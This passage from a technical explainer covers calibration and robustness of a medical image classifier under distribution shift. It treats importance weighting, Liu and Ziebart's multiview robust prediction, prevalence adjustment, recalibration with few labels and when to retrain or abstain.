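Even with perfect weights, a few reference images can dominate the result. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would give about the same precision:

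n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

For 1,000 reference images, 800 of them from scanner A, the weights above give an effective sample size of 640. The loss is modest because the weights depend on one piece of metadata with two values.

Weights based on many features are far more costly. Suppose a feature follows N(0,1) in the reference set and N(1,1) in use. The density ratio is exp(x − 0.5), and the average of its square over the reference distribution is e = 2.718. If d independent features each move by one standard deviation, the averages multiply, so

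n_eff ≈ n / eᵈ

If one feature has moved this far, 1,000 reference cases have an effective sample size of about 368. This falls to 135 with two such features and about 7 with five. An encoding condensed to 64 numbers could easily contain five such features.

The average squared weight can be infinite. For a normal feature with a fixed mean, this happens if its variance in use is at least twice its variance in the reference set. The theoretical guarantees for importance weighting require this average to be finite, so they no longer apply in that case.

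Simulations with only two features avoid most of this difficulty. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) proposes a calibration method for covariate shift and tests it on two normally distributed features that each shift by 0.89 standard deviations. With that shift, 1,000 cases would still have an effective size of about 200. In a second simulation, both features are uniformly distributed and 36% of the new inputs lie outside the range of the old ones. The method reduced calibration error in both simulations, but its success in the second depends on how the labels behave outside the old range, which can't be determined from density ratios.

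Choosing a small view for the weights keeps the effective sample size high. The hospital can weight by scanner alone if the images from each scanner look the same as before. It could also fit a separate temperature for each scanner, here 1.7 for scanner A and 4.8 for scanner B. These temperatures stay correct no matter how the mix of scanners changes, and they avoid the trade-off between old and new images. Neither approach helps with a scanner missing from the reference set.

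### A classifier with several feature views

Liu and Ziebart address the same weakness by changing how the classifier makes predictions. Liu and Ziebart (2017), in *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views*, set up a game between a predictor and an opponent who chooses the labels. The predictor picks probabilities P̂(y|x) to minimise the average log loss on the new inputs, while the opponent picks label probabilities to maximise it:

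min over P̂, max over the opponent's P̌, of the average of −log P̂(y|x)

Without any restriction, the opponent could make every prediction wrong, and the safest strategy would be to give every class the same probability. Liu and Ziebart therefore require the opponent's labels to reproduce certain averages from the training data. One such average might be the mean of a blood marker among patients with pneumonia. In the version with a single view, the best prediction is

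P̂(y|x) ∝ exp( [P_train(x)/P_use(x)] θ · φ(x, y) )

where φ lists the features whose averages must match and θ contains their fitted weights. The ratio in front is the inverse of the importance weight. It is small where training data are scarce compared with new data, so there the exponent is close to zero and every class gets nearly the same probability. The opponent has more freedom in those regions, because the training averages say little about them.

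This caution can become excessive when there are many features. If one feature moves far from its training distribution, the ratio for the whole input becomes small, and the classifier loses the evidence from the other features too. To avoid this, Liu and Ziebart divide the features into views and assume that some of them generalise to the new data.

Write x_v for the features in one such view and x_r for the rest. Liu and Ziebart reweight the training data so that x_r, given x_v, follows its new distribution, while x_v keeps its old one. The averages for this view then come from the distribution P_train(x_v) P_use(x_r|x_v), and the ratio in the exponent becomes

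P_train(x_v) P_use(x_r|x_v) / [P_use(x_v) P_use(x_r|x_v)] = P_train(x_v) / P_use(x_v)

The ratio for the view depends only on the view itself. With G for the views assumed to generalise and O for the others, the full prediction is

P̂(y|x) ∝ exp( Σ_G [P_train(x_v)/P_use(x_v)] θ_v · φ_v(x_v, y) + [P_train(x)/P_use(x)] Σ_O θ_v · φ_v(x_v, y) )

Suppose blood tests and an X-ray each add 2 to the logit for pneumonia, so ordinary logistic regression gives a probability of 98%. The patient's X-ray comes from a new scanner, so the ratio is 0.1 for the whole input but 0.9 for the blood tests alone. With the same fitted weights, the single-view method gives a logit of 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 and a probability of 60%. The multiview method gives a logit of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 = 2 and a probability of 88%.

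At its two extremes, the framework reduces to older methods. It becomes the single-view robust method if no view generalises, and importance weighting if the generalisation distribution is the new input distribution.

Large weights are also a problem for the multiview method. Suppose five independent features have each moved by one standard deviation and a sixth has not moved. The sixth is the natural choice of a view that generalises, but the averages for that view must be reweighted to the new distribution of the other five. The 1,000 training cases again have an effective sample size of about 7. In practice, Liu and Ziebart limit the size of the estimated ratios, which reduces the variance but introduces some bias.

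### Results of the multiview classifier

Liu and Ziebart compared the method with three others on four small public datasets, treating each feature as a view. They drew 100 training and 100 test examples unevenly to create a shift, and repeated this 30 times for each dataset. They also used news documents in six categories, with word features from two languages in each set, for example English and French for training and German and French for testing. The table gives the log losses, where lower is better.

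| Data | Multiview | Single-view robust | Importance weighting | Logistic regression | Even guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 1.039 | 1.105 | 1.299 | 1.385 | 1.58 |
| Vertebral | 0.577 | 0.830 | 0.810 | 0.811 | 1.58 |
| Vehicle | 1.68 | 1.82 | 2.59 | 2.82 | 2.00 |
| Spam | 0.853 | 1.804 | 0.969 | 1.981 | 1.00 |
| English-French to German-French | 1.88 | 2.44 | 10.39 | 11.04 | 2.58 |
| English-German to French-German | 1.69 | 2.38 | 6.15 | 6.53 | 2.58 |
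| Italian-German to French-German | 1.96 | 2.48 | 7.59 | 8.40 | 2.58 |
| English-Italian to German-Italian | 1.94 | 2.54 | 8.31 | 12.72 | 2.58 |

The last column is the loss from giving every class the same probability, assuming base-2 logarithms. Liu and Ziebart do not state the base, but base 2 fits their remark that the single-view method was close to guessing on the documents.

The multiview method had the lowest loss on every dataset, though on Seed it was not significantly better than the single-view method. On Spam its loss was 0.853, against 0.969 for importance weighting and 1.804 for the single-view method. A loss of 1.804 is much worse than guessing, which is surprising because the single-view method is designed to make cautious predictions. Its guarantee assumes accurate density ratios, and 100 examples are probably too few to estimate them for 57 features.

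For English-French to German-French, a loss of 1.88 means that the multiview method gave the correct category a typical probability of 27%, compared with 17% for guessing. Importance weighting typically gave it less than 0.1%, because it made confident wrong predictions. This is an unusually severe test, since the features in one view summarised English words in training but German words in use. P(y|x) probably changed for that view, so the experiment may show mainly that it helps to ignore a view whose features no longer mean what they did in training.

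Liu and Ziebart also tried a version that minimises the error rate instead of the log loss, with all features in a single view. It classified 75.7% of the Spam examples correctly, compared with 72.4% for a support vector machine, a standard classifier. Importance weighting left the support vector machine's accuracy unchanged on all four small datasets.

The method makes predictions under covariate shift but does not test for it. It produces no p-value and has no false-alarm rate, so a hospital would still need a separate monitor. It does measure shift to choose the views. On the four small datasets, a feature counts as generalising if the KL divergences between its training and new distributions, in both directions, add up to less than 0.1. Liu and Ziebart give no reason for this cut-off, which does not vary with the sample size.

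### Adjusting for prevalence

If the rate of pneumonia has changed but patients with and without pneumonia look the same as before, the hospital should use a different correction. Under label shift, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of pneumonia for every patient by the same factor. With π for the old rate and π′ for the new one,

new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)]

In the earlier example, the share of flagged patients rises from 17% to 24%, and the label shift calculation gives a rise in pneumonia from 10% to 20%. The odds of pneumonia therefore increase by a factor of 2.25, which raises its probability from 47% to 67% for a flagged patient and from 2.4% to 5.3% for an unflagged one.

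If the shift was really a covariate shift, suspicious-looking images became more common, but the probability of pneumonia given an image did not change. The old probabilities of 47% and 2.4% are then still correct, and only 13% of patients have pneumonia. The adjustment would make a perfectly calibrated classifier overstate that probability by 6.9 percentage points on average. If the shift was really a label shift, leaving the classifier unadjusted would understate the probability of pneumonia by the same amount.

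Temperature scaling is also unsuitable for correcting a change in prevalence. The prevalence adjustment adds the same amount to every logit, here ln 2.25 = 0.81. Temperature scaling instead divides every logit by T, so T = 2 raises a probability of 5% to 19% and lowers one of 95% to 81%. With labels from the new patients, the hospital could fit both changes at once using Platt scaling, an older method that replaces the logit z with az + b.

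Comparing the classifier's outputs with an encoding, as in the experiments on identifying the type of shift, can suggest which correction to use, but labels are better evidence. In this example, flagged patients have pneumonia 67% of the time under label shift and 47% of the time under covariate shift. A one-sided test at the 5% level would need labels for about 40 randomly chosen flagged patients to distinguish the two with 80% power. The hospital sees 60 flagged patients a week (24% of 250 images).

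### Choosing what to do after an alarm

A small set of labels is therefore the best first step if the hospital can get them reasonably soon. They can show whether the alarm matters. In the Massachusetts records, the classifier became better at finding some conditions during the pandemic, so lowering its confidence on those would have been a mistake.

Medical researchers have a standard test for this purpose. Mattei and Loureiro trace it to the statistician David Cox and report that the test and its variants are still widely used in medicine. In 1958, Cox fitted what is now called the inverse temperature, 1/T, to binary predictions. A value of 1 is consistent with perfect calibration, a value below 1 means the probabilities are too extreme, and a value above 1 means they vary too little. A hospital using a clinical model could repeat the test on recent patients and add the constant b from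 Platt scaling to detect a change in prevalence.

Recalibrating on very few labels can make calibration worse. In the scanner example, the adjusted confidence is 6 points too high after the shift. With 52 labelled images, the standard error of the measured accuracy is also 6 points, so on average a correction based on them would be no better than keeping the old temperature. With 250 images, the standard error falls to 2.7 points and the correction is worthwhile.

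If the classifier makes no errors on the sample, the best temperature is zero, which gives every prediction a confidence of 100%. A classifier that is 90% accurate has a 12% chance of classifying all 20 images in a sample correctly. Requiring the temperature to be at least 1, or adding a small penalty for extreme probabilities, keeps the temperature from falling to zero.

Recalibration cannot restore information that is missing from the images or that the classifier does not use. If a new scanner blurs small opacities, raising the temperature lowers the classifier's confidence but does not change the order of the patients' probabilities, and the classifier misses the same cases. The hospital needs to correct the scanner settings or retrain the classifier.

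Retraining has a risk of its own. Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, describe a classifier from hospital A that engineers update with images from hospital B's new scanners. The new version may be better at hospital B but worse for the patients at hospital A. Under covariate shift, they bound the change in average loss on the original population by the sum of four terms:

|change| ≤ old model's generalisation gap + new model's generalisation gap + difference between their training losses + shift penalty

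A generalisation gap is the difference between a model's loss on its training sample and its loss on the population the sample came from. The shift penalty is at most the distance between the two input distributions multiplied by the new model's sensitivity to changes in its input. Changes to the model cause part of the difference between the training losses. If the two models' logits differ by an average distance of 0.1 on the new sample, this part is at most 0.14 in log loss.

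Anjidani and colleagues combine the model change and the shift into a score for deciding whether to release an update. They report that the score correlates strongly with the size of the change in loss and identifies harmful updates well on image benchmarks. However, the bound is on the absolute change, so a large value could also accompany an improvement. A hospital that has kept its labelled reference images can measure the change directly by running both models on them. The four terms are then more useful for explaining a deterioration than for detecting it.

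There is less evidence on when to retrain than on how to recalibrate. In the Toronto replay of mortality predictions, updating after alarms worked better than updating at fixed intervals, but the reported gain was too large to be credible. The update schedule also matters less than which labels are available. In the mammography study by Kelly and colleagues, for example, diagnoses took 39 months to confirm, so a classifier retrained on 60 days of data would learn nothing about them.

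Until labels arrive, the hospital can let the classifier abstain and send the affected patients to a radiologist. Abstaining only when confidence is low can miss errors, because confidence is least reliable after a shift. Ovadia and colleagues tested this on DNA sequences from a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar bacteria. Among predictions with at least 90% confidence, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time.

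Metadata can give a safer rule. If the alarm comes from one new scanner that takes 10% of the images, radiologists can read all 25 of its weekly images without the classifier's help. Their readings also provide labels, and after ten weeks there are 250, enough to fit a separate temperature for that scanner.
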